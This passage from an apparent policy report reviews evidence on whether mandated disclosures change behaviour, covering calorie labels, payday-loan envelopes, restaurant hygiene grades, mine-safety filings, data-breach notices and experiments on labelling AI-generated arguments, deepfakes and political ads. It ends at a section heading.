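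Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. They combined 16 randomized studies, with 9,850 participants, to estimate how labels affect the food people select. On average, labels reduced the calories selected by 0.06 standard deviations. For an average meal of 600 calories, with an assumed standard deviation of 185 calories, this is a reduction of about 11 calories, or 1.8%, with a likely range of 6 to 15 calories. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* compares 11 calories to about two almonds.

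The reviewers are confident in that estimate but less sure how labels affect what people actually eat. Eight studies suggest a larger reduction, about 35 calories per meal, though most were short laboratory studies.

Clarke and colleagues think that even small calorie reductions could improve public health if governments required labels widely. That is plausible, but it assumes that people keep responding to the labels and don't make up the calories later in the day. The randomized studies of food selection can't establish whether this is true, because the longest exposed people to labels for only 13 weeks.

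*Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) used Starbucks sales records to study New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts. It compared New York stores with stores in Boston and Philadelphia, where Starbucks did not post calories. In New York, the average transaction fell 6%, from 247 calories to 232, according to the restaurant trade site QSRweb. Customers bought fewer food items and chose lower-calorie ones, but hardly changed their drinks.

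The reduction was larger than average among customers who had averaged more than 250 calories per transaction. They cut their calories by 26%, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where the three researchers worked. The reduction in New York lasted at least ten months. Opponents of calorie-posting laws had said that restaurants already gave this information on their websites and in brochures. If so, the law's main effect was to put calorie counts where customers would see them before ordering.

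Labels have not always had such a lasting effect. *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks*, a review article, describes a US fast-food chain where calories per transaction fell by 60 when labels appeared, but the reduction shrank to 23 over the following year. Customers may have stopped noticing the labels.

Calorie labels may work better when they explain the number. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns* summarizes an analysis by Sinclair and colleagues that combined earlier experiments. People shown only calorie counts selected 31 fewer calories, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. When labels also gave context or interpretation, the reduction was 67 calories. But the likely range for that second figure is about 18 to 117 calories, which includes 31, so the analysis does not firmly establish that adding an explanation helped.

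### Telling borrowers what a loan costs

Payday lenders offer small loans that borrowers must repay on their next payday. A typical lender charges $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, which usually works out to an annual percentage rate (APR, the yearly cost of the loan as a percentage) of well over 400%. US law required lenders to disclose the APR, but in a phone survey of 185 customers, about half said they did not know the typical rate, and many of the others gave a figure close to the fee, such as 17%.

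In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2010) tested whether a better explanation of payday loans would reduce borrowing. They persuaded a national lender to put its customers' cash in specially printed envelopes at 77 stores in 11 states. Each store used different envelopes on different days, in random order. One design compared the APR of a payday loan, 443%, with the rates on credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages. Another added up the fees in dollars, showing that borrowing $300 cost $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. A third showed how long people typically took to repay. A control group got the lender's ordinary envelope.

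Over about the next four months, customers in the control group had a payday loan in 54% of their pay periods. The envelope that added up the dollars reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%, and reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly, which is encouraging because critics of disclosure often expect only sophisticated people to benefit.

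The dollar envelope was the only one that reliably reduced how often people borrowed. But Bertrand and Morse could not rule out that all three designs worked equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for clear cost information in general than for showing dollars instead of percentages. Only about a fifth of the customers they asked agreed to take part. Some borrowers may also have gone to other lenders, whose records the researchers did not have, although the effect was about as large in areas with no competing store. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) adds that the lender did not change its behavior during the experiment. A lender forced by law to print such envelopes might look for ways to offset their effect.

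The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 applied a similar idea nationwide. Since February 2010, US credit-card statements have had to show how long it would take to pay off the balance with only minimum payments, what that would cost, and the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks, comparing consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover.

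The share of account holders paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that overall payments changed, and some customers who chose the 36-month amount might otherwise have paid more. The disclosure saved customers at most about $57 million a year in interest.

The same law also limited fees. For instance, banks could now charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if the customers had agreed to such fees in advance. The fee limits saved customers about $11.9 billion a year, roughly 200 times the most the disclosure could have saved. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money by raising interest rates or lending less.

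The comparison is striking because both measures came from one law and applied to the same customers. It doesn't show that a state should always regulate conduct instead of requiring disclosure, because Congress knew which fees it wanted to limit, while California did not yet know which AI safeguards to require.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The credit-card disclosure had little effect and probably did little harm, but disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

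In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisors or estimators. Advisors examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest.

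Advisors suggested an average of $20.16 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $24.16 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69, and they earned less, though the drop in earnings was of borderline statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisors' behavior. Advisors who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisors may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called "moral licensing".

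As the dissertation acknowledges, the jar experiment was flawed because participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. On average, advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000. In this experiment, estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. Disclosure can thus improve the listener's judgment while worsening the advice, and whether the listener benefits depends on which effect is larger.

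Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some researchers think feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the perverse effects of disclosure in real life. Cain and Banker doubt this, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is best, and the patient has no obvious way to correct for that.

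These experiments concern personal advice, so they provide little evidence about disclosures such as calorie counts or lists of datasets. They are more relevant to a chatbot that recommends products and discloses that its operator earns a commission. The operator could respond to the disclosure by making the recommendations more enthusiastic.

Clauses that people ignore when they sign a contract can also harm them psychologically once they discover they have been defrauded, as Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found in four studies (*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, 2019).

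### Is mandated disclosure a failed method?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think these disappointments stem from mandated disclosure itself. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosures, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. After reviewing research on many such rules, they concluded that failure is "inherent in the technique". In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

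They argue that most people don't want to study every decision, and that each new notice leaves less attention for the others. Even a willing reader may not understand the information or know how to use it. Lawmakers and companies can also choose the wrong facts or present them badly. Suppose a disclosure works only if the legislature picks useful information, the company presents it clearly, and the customer notices it, understands it and acts on it. If each of the five happens 70% of the time, independently of the others, the disclosure works about 17% of the time.

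Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that the costs of mandated disclosure usually exceed its benefits, and that it displaces better regulation because a legislature can pass a disclosure law and claim to have dealt with the problem. The credit-card results support their preference for more direct measures, although Congress adopted disclosure requirements and direct measures in the same law.

Critics accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion. Schwarcz (2024), in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, calls the book important and persuasive but too pessimistic. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Calorie counts on menus are a fair example. A reduction of eleven calories is a small benefit, but customers need almost no time to read the number, and Bollinger and colleagues found that posting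 calorie counts did not reduce Starbucks' profits on average.

Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, points out that companies use unreadable documents of their own to bind customers. If people can't make good use of a government-mandated disclosure, they can't give meaningful consent to a license agreement either. Radin asks whether Ben-Shahar and Schneider would leave those customers to look after themselves. *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reply to critics, calls for alternatives that address such problems more directly. That is a reasonable aim, but someone still has to find an alternative for each problem.

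In *TMI?*, Bubb agrees that disclosure often fails when it is meant to teach people enough to make a careful decision. But he argues that disclosures meant only to push people in a particular direction, such as a picture of a tumor on a cigarette pack, can work without much thought from the reader. He criticizes this approach on other grounds.

### Why some disclosures do better than others

Defenders of disclosure usually argue that simple, timely and comparable information works better than long documents. The studies broadly support this, but they differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. For example, Bakos and colleagues counted people who opened a document, while Bollinger and colleagues measured what people bought.

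Of the possible reasons some disclosures work better than others, location has the clearest support. Starbucks customers could apparently find calorie counts elsewhere before the law required them on menus, but they changed their orders once the numbers appeared there. By contrast, many banks put the credit-card notice only on the monthly statement, according to Agarwal and colleagues, so customers who managed their accounts online had to open a PDF to see it.

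Disclosures also seem to work better when they leave less for the reader to figure out. The APR is accurate and easy to compare across loans, but a borrower has to know what a normal rate is and convert a percentage into money. The envelopes gave borrowers either the comparison or the dollar amount. A software license gives readers neither kind of help, which may be why people ignore it even on a screen they can't avoid.

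To act on a disclosure, people also need something they can easily do differently. A Starbucks customer can skip the muffin, but a cardholder who learns the cost of minimum payments may not have the money to pay more. Most payday borrowers couldn't get cheaper credit, but they could borrow less. The effect of the dollar envelope grew after the first pay period, perhaps because borrowers needed time to adjust their budgets.

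By these standards, a notice that a chatbot is artificial is well designed, although it gives users no reason to do anything. A training-data summary under AB 2013 is closer to a software license. It is on a separate web page, each developer chooses its own format, and few readers could tell from the size of a dataset whether a model suits them. The EU's template makes summaries easier to compare, but readers must still work out what a list of web domains means for them. A hospital choosing between models would probably learn more from a single error rate on medical questions, measured the same way for each model.

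Bubb advises testing which disclosures work instead of presuming that they do or don't. Bertrand and Morse show that a company can run such a test in its ordinary business. Before writing a notice's wording into law, a state could ask a chatbot operator to show different versions to randomly chosen users and measure what they do next.

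## Do disclosure rules change the companies that must disclose?

A disclosure rule can change a company even if hardly any customers read what it publishes. US mines became safer after their owners had to tell investors about hazards that were already listed on a government website. But companies can also improve a published figure without improving what it measures. The most famous success of disclosure, Los Angeles's restaurant grades, is also now in serious doubt.

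### Changing the recipe

Calorie labels only slightly change what customers choose, but a manufacturer that changes a recipe affects everyone who eats the product, including people who never look at a label. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) examined 60 studies from 11 countries for changes in both consumer choices and product recipes. After labeling began, the artificial trans fat in products fell by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%.

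The trans-fat estimate comes from only three studies, and its likely range is about 38% to 91%. The sodium estimate comes from four, and the true reduction could be less than 1%. According to Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), the researchers found no significant change in the calories, saturated fat, sugar or fiber in products, though few studies had looked at these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which manufacturers may find easier to change than naturally occurring fat or calories.

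In the United States, labels have had to list trans fat since January 1, 2006. Manufacturers then made substantial changes to their recipes, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. The labeling rule probably contributed, but manufacturers also faced other pressures. Doctors were linking trans fat to heart disease, and New York City voted that same year to ban it from restaurants, so companies that expected more bans had a reason to change their recipes even if customers ignored the labels.

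Researchers disagree about whether the design of a label affects what manufacturers do. Shangguan and colleagues found that neither the type of label nor whether it was mandatory made a consistent difference. A review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, suggests that design does matter. Nearly all the studies of interpretive labels, which judge the food with traffic-light colors or a seal of approval, found some change in recipes, while the two studies of labels that gave only numbers found none. If the review is right, the labels that influence manufacturers most are also the ones American courts are more likely to treat as opinions.

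Even an interpretive label doesn't always change what companies sell. New York City made chain restaurants put a warning icon beside very salty dishes. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* found that they offered just as many of these dishes about a year later, but notes that restaurants may need more time to respond.

### Telling investors what was already public

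The best evidence that disclosure can change a company's conduct comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also produced the conflict-minerals rule, requires public companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their regular financial reports. They must also file a special notice when they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious safety breach. Mine operators already had to give their safety records to the federal mine-safety agency, which published them on its website. The law therefore made almost no new information public and mainly put existing information where investors would see it.

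Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the new duty reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* says the study covered 151 mine owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the drop in citations. The agreement between the two measures also helps, because a mine might fail to report an injury but government inspectors write the citations.

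Investors seem to have been the reason safety improved. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The typical share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. However, the safety improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity compared with the other mines.

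Investors responded when Congress expanded disclosure rules in 1964. The new law extended the reporting duties of companies listed on stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", outside the exchanges. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the companies that the law affected most with listed companies that already had to report. Between the bill's proposal and the date it took effect, the affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more than the comparison group's, after the usual adjustments for risk. They gained roughly another 3.5% around the time each company announced that it had begun to comply.

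Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the duty to report made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. This inference is reasonable, but they measured share prices, not what managers did. They also could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders who had been profiting from secrecy.

In both cases the readers were a small number of professional investors who could sell their shares the same day. A company whose shares don't trade publicly would face less of this pressure, though it may still need to raise money from investors who read its reports.

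### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants post their latest health inspection result in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the scores. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the number instead of a letter.

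In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 of these restaurants. Mandatory cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one) and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, and concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

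Their study became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and his co-authors had also believed the finding. They began to doubt it while designing a randomized trial of grades in Seattle, when they noticed that foodborne hospitalizations vary so much from year to year that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect.

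Jin and Leslie had hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected data from 1983 to 2009, along with reports of salmonella cases going back to 1964. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the southern part of the state just before the grades began. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers then adopted strict safety measures, and illness fell throughout Southern California. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no new restaurant grades.

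Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grades in 1998. The method detected a benefit about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's method, which used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. Outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness was falling while these other disorders were rising, but Jin and Leslie's model was built on the assumption that both followed the same trend. Averaging the two hid much of the fall in foodborne illness elsewhere, which made the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and let the trends differ, the benefit disappeared.

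In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospitalizations fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have had benefits beyond the county. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that its illness rates had been falling since 1994. Any spillover should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants.

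The critics are more convincing, because the outbreak explains both the timing and the reach of the decline. But they did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The grades may well have changed where people ate and how hard restaurants tried to get an A, but nobody has convincingly shown that they reduced illness.

For a time, some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. Jin and Leslie found that scores there rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as where display was mandatory. The official grade may therefore have mattered more than the legal duty to show it, although Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

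### Better numbers without better conduct

Jin and Leslie themselves found a reason to distrust the higher scores. Before the letter grades, scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards, many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Inspectors most likely overlooked a small violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed the grade.

Other cities had similar trouble. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Customers learn little from a grade that nearly every restaurant gets, and restaurants have less reason to clean if their grade depends on which inspector visits.

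The consequences were more serious when New York and Pennsylvania published surgeons' death rates for heart-bypass operations in the early 1990s. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying and ten with a 20% risk. Her expected death rate is 2.9%. If she turns away the ten sickest patients, it falls to 1%, although she is no better at surgery. The states adjusted their figures for patients' health, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that a formula leaves out, so she could still improve her published rate by turning those patients away.

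David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national records of elderly heart patients. They found that the report cards led surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients. The cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they raised costs and worsened health, especially for the sickest patients. The study covered only the report cards' first few years, so later improvements in the adjustments might have reduced the harm.

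Pollution figures have a different weakness: the companies produce them themselves. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. James Hamilton calculated in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

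Some of that decline was probably real, but it is hard to say how much. Factories often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported total even if emissions stay the same. A factory can also switch to a chemical that isn't on the list, or use just less than the amount that triggers reporting. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. Other environmental laws also became stricter in the same period, and they may account for some of the real reduction.

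Leslie has warned that a published grade can distort even honest efforts. He told Stanford GSB (2005) that if someone graded health insurers, they might try for a high grade even where its criteria did not suit them.

### When a company loses people's data

All US states require companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal information. Supporters hoped that the embarrassment and expense of giving notice would make companies protect data better. The laws can also help people even if companies don't change, because a person who receives a notice can watch her bank account or freeze her credit.

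*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state adopted a data breach disclosure law, and against states that had not yet adopted one. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version of the study, with data from 2002 to 2007, found a 2% reduction in identity theft, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

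Both figures are modest, and neither measures companies' security directly. Part of the reduction may come from customers protecting themselves. The figures may also understate the laws' effect, because people who have received a notice may be more likely to discover and report a theft. In 2024, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* still described the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled".

Reputation is a weak threat here because victims of identity theft usually can't tell which company lost their data, and after notices from enough companies they may stop blaming any of them. Many breach laws give companies a more concrete incentive to protect customers, because a company that encrypts its data doesn't have to send an embarrassing notice if that data is stolen.

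The laws also differ from state to state. An article described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* criticizes legal scholars for treating them only as a way to inform consumers. Some also require notice to regulators or credit agencies, some let victims sue, and they set different thresholds for how serious a breach must be to require reporting. An average across all the states can therefore hide the fact that some laws work well while others have no effect.

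### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer the best-known explanation of these mixed results in *Full Disclosure* (2007). In their account, disclosure changes a company's behavior in two stages. First, the people who receive the information must use it in choices they already make, so it has to reach them at the right moment and in a usable form. Then the company must notice that their choices have changed, connect the change to the disclosure, and find it worthwhile to respond. A rule can fail at the first stage if customers ignore a report, or at the second if they act on it in ways the company never detects.

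Restaurant grades fit this account almost perfectly, and according to Ho and colleagues the Los Angeles study was the main evidence for it. The reanalysis weakens that example without refuting the theory. Diners apparently did use the grades, and restaurants had a financial reason to respond, which are the two stages that Fung, Graham and Weil describe. But both stages can work while the public gains little, if the easiest way for restaurants to respond is to persuade inspectors to overlook violations.

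Later work with Yelp, the restaurant-review website, supports the theory more directly. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were then less likely to get a second one. The city had already been scoring these restaurants, so, as with the mines, the gain came from showing people an existing score when they were making a decision.

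The mining and trans-fat cases suggest that a disclosure's readers need some power over the company, but need not be numerous or ordinary consumers. Fund managers could sell a mining company's shares, and regulators could ban an ingredient. The companies also had a practical way to respond. A mine could become safer while losing 0.9% of its productivity, and a baker could use a different fat, but a candy manufacturer would have a harder time removing the sugar from its bars.

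The more convincing successes also used a measure that was difficult to fake. A laboratory can test a cookie for trans fat, and inspectors write a mine's citations. The surgeons' death rates were accurate too, but surgeons could change them by choosing their patients, so a measure has to be hard to manipulate as well as accurate.

AI disclosures will meet these conditions to different degrees. Business customers could require a particular safety result in their contracts. But if the developer chooses the test questions, it can pick ones its model already handles well, much as a surgeon can pick healthy patients. If an outside tester used secret questions, the developer would find it harder to improve the result without improving the model.

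## Do AI labels change what people believe or do?

AI labels partly protect people against deception but, as far as anyone has shown, do little or nothing to protect them against persuasion. Most readers believe a label when they see one, and it makes them somewhat less likely to think that a picture shows a real event. But a labeled AI-written argument persuades them about as much as an unlabeled one. Labels can also make people doubt true statements or distrust whoever disclosed the use of AI, and platforms leave much AI-made content unlabeled.

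### Labels on arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no label.

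The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, which is effectively no difference. The likely range for this difference is 1.7 points less to 2 points more, so a label might still remove a little under a fifth of the messages' effect. Participants had paid attention to the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message.

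A good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so this result is less discouraging than it sounds. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a label that made people reject them wouldn't have helped readers. The experiment doesn't show how a label affects a misleading message. Its label also described the author as an "expert AI model", which is more flattering than the wording any law requires. A plain "AI-generated" label might have a larger effect.

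### Warnings on fake videos

A fake confession is a better test of whether labels protect people, because anyone who knows it is fake has no reason to rely on it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, one of which used a video of a fictional official seeming to admit taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% of viewers concluded from the video that he was guilty. Among those warned beforehand that it was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. In a comparison group that saw the video with noise covering the confession, 10.4% did. The warning therefore removed only about half of the video's effect.

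In another of the experiments, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on it to find Carter guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not fully explain why people relied on the video.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that because Carter was fictional, participants may have assumed the video was meant to show what happened in the story. The groups in the first comparison were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. But Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern among 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a video of a fake witness accusing a politician of being the driver. A warning made viewers less likely to blame him, but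 they still blamed him more than people who had not seen the video. The warning said the content was "likely to be false", which is stronger than an ordinary AI-use label.

Warnings can also make people doubt real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the same deepfake warning on a genuine recording of the confession, the share of people who found Carter guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

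### Labels on pictures and headlines

In *Implied Authenticity Effect* (April 2025), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events in them had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had a nearly identical effect.

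That is useful for lawmakers, because a factual label is easier to defend in court than a warning. The factual label did less well in an earlier American experiment. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues, that "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while the harsher word "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27.

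Making people more skeptical helps only if the content is false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision, so the label would be especially unfair to a reporter who had used AI only to shorten a sentence.

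A more detailed label could correct that assumption, but it might do the publisher more harm. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a small study of 40 news readers, found that a detailed disclosure reduced trust and subscriptions, while a one-line disclosure did not reduce trust. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often, one of the few signs that a label can make people more careful.

Other experiments suggest that people use AI labels to judge whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked people to judge claims paired with real or AI-made pictures. The main study had 1,342 participants, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *AI labels in practice*. Participants relied on whether the picture had a label, although a true report can have an AI-made illustration and a false one can have a real photograph.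 Labels did not make them pay more attention to whether a claim was true.

The effect on written information is less consistent. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 people who were told that AI had produced a text with 391 who saw no source, and found no significant difference in trust or willingness to share. An experiment with more than 400 people, reported by The Debrief, found that the label could make false scientific claims more credible and true ones less so, though one such result is not enough to base a law on.

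### What it costs to admit using AI

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Datbot's *AI transparency with customers* reports that trust fell by 18% among investors who learned that AI had helped make an advertisement and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

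Being exposed by someone else reduces trust more than disclosing AI use does, but that may not be enough to persuade people to disclose. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% by being caught. On average, the designer would lose less trust by staying silent unless the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. A fine changes this calculation only if someone is likely to enforce it.

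The best-known evidence on sales is a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, in which a financial company's sales calls reached more than 6,200 customers. When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, chatbots sold as well as proficient human staff. When customers were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Chatbots were much less capable and familiar then, so a similar disclosure might reduce purchases less today.

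More recent studies measure clicks and likes. In research from New York University and Emory University, ads created entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than human-made ones, but labeling ads as AI-generated cut clicks by 31.5% (*Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, 2025). Carney, Riveros and Tully analyzed 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels* reports a 7% to 8% reduction in likes.

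When a label reduces clicks or likes, the advertiser or creator loses, but the audience may benefit. Some people would rather not spend time on AI-made posts, and a label helps them avoid those posts even if nothing in them is false. Labels are difficult for lawmakers to require because the people who would lose most from a label are often the ones who have to apply it.

### Labels on political advertisements

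Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates. Viewers found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried AI disclaimers, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. The effect was clearest for attack ads, where viewers rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy than the one who made the ad. Brennen told Marketplace, in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), that "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI".

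A penalty for the attacker helps the victim somewhat and may deter campaigns from making deepfakes. But a viewer can dislike an attacker and still believe the attack, as the experiments with fake confessions suggest. The penalty also falls on campaigns that comply, while campaigns that hide their use of AI avoid it unless someone finds out.

Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that an AI disclaimer made viewers more skeptical of an advertisement that contained no AI-made content. The research came from a foundation run by political consultants, who have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but it fits the other findings. A label might therefore hurt a campaign that used AI only to sharpen a photograph about as much as one that used it to invent a speech. Viewers in the New York University study still wanted disclaimers whenever a campaign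 used AI, even for innocuous purposes.

### How much platforms label

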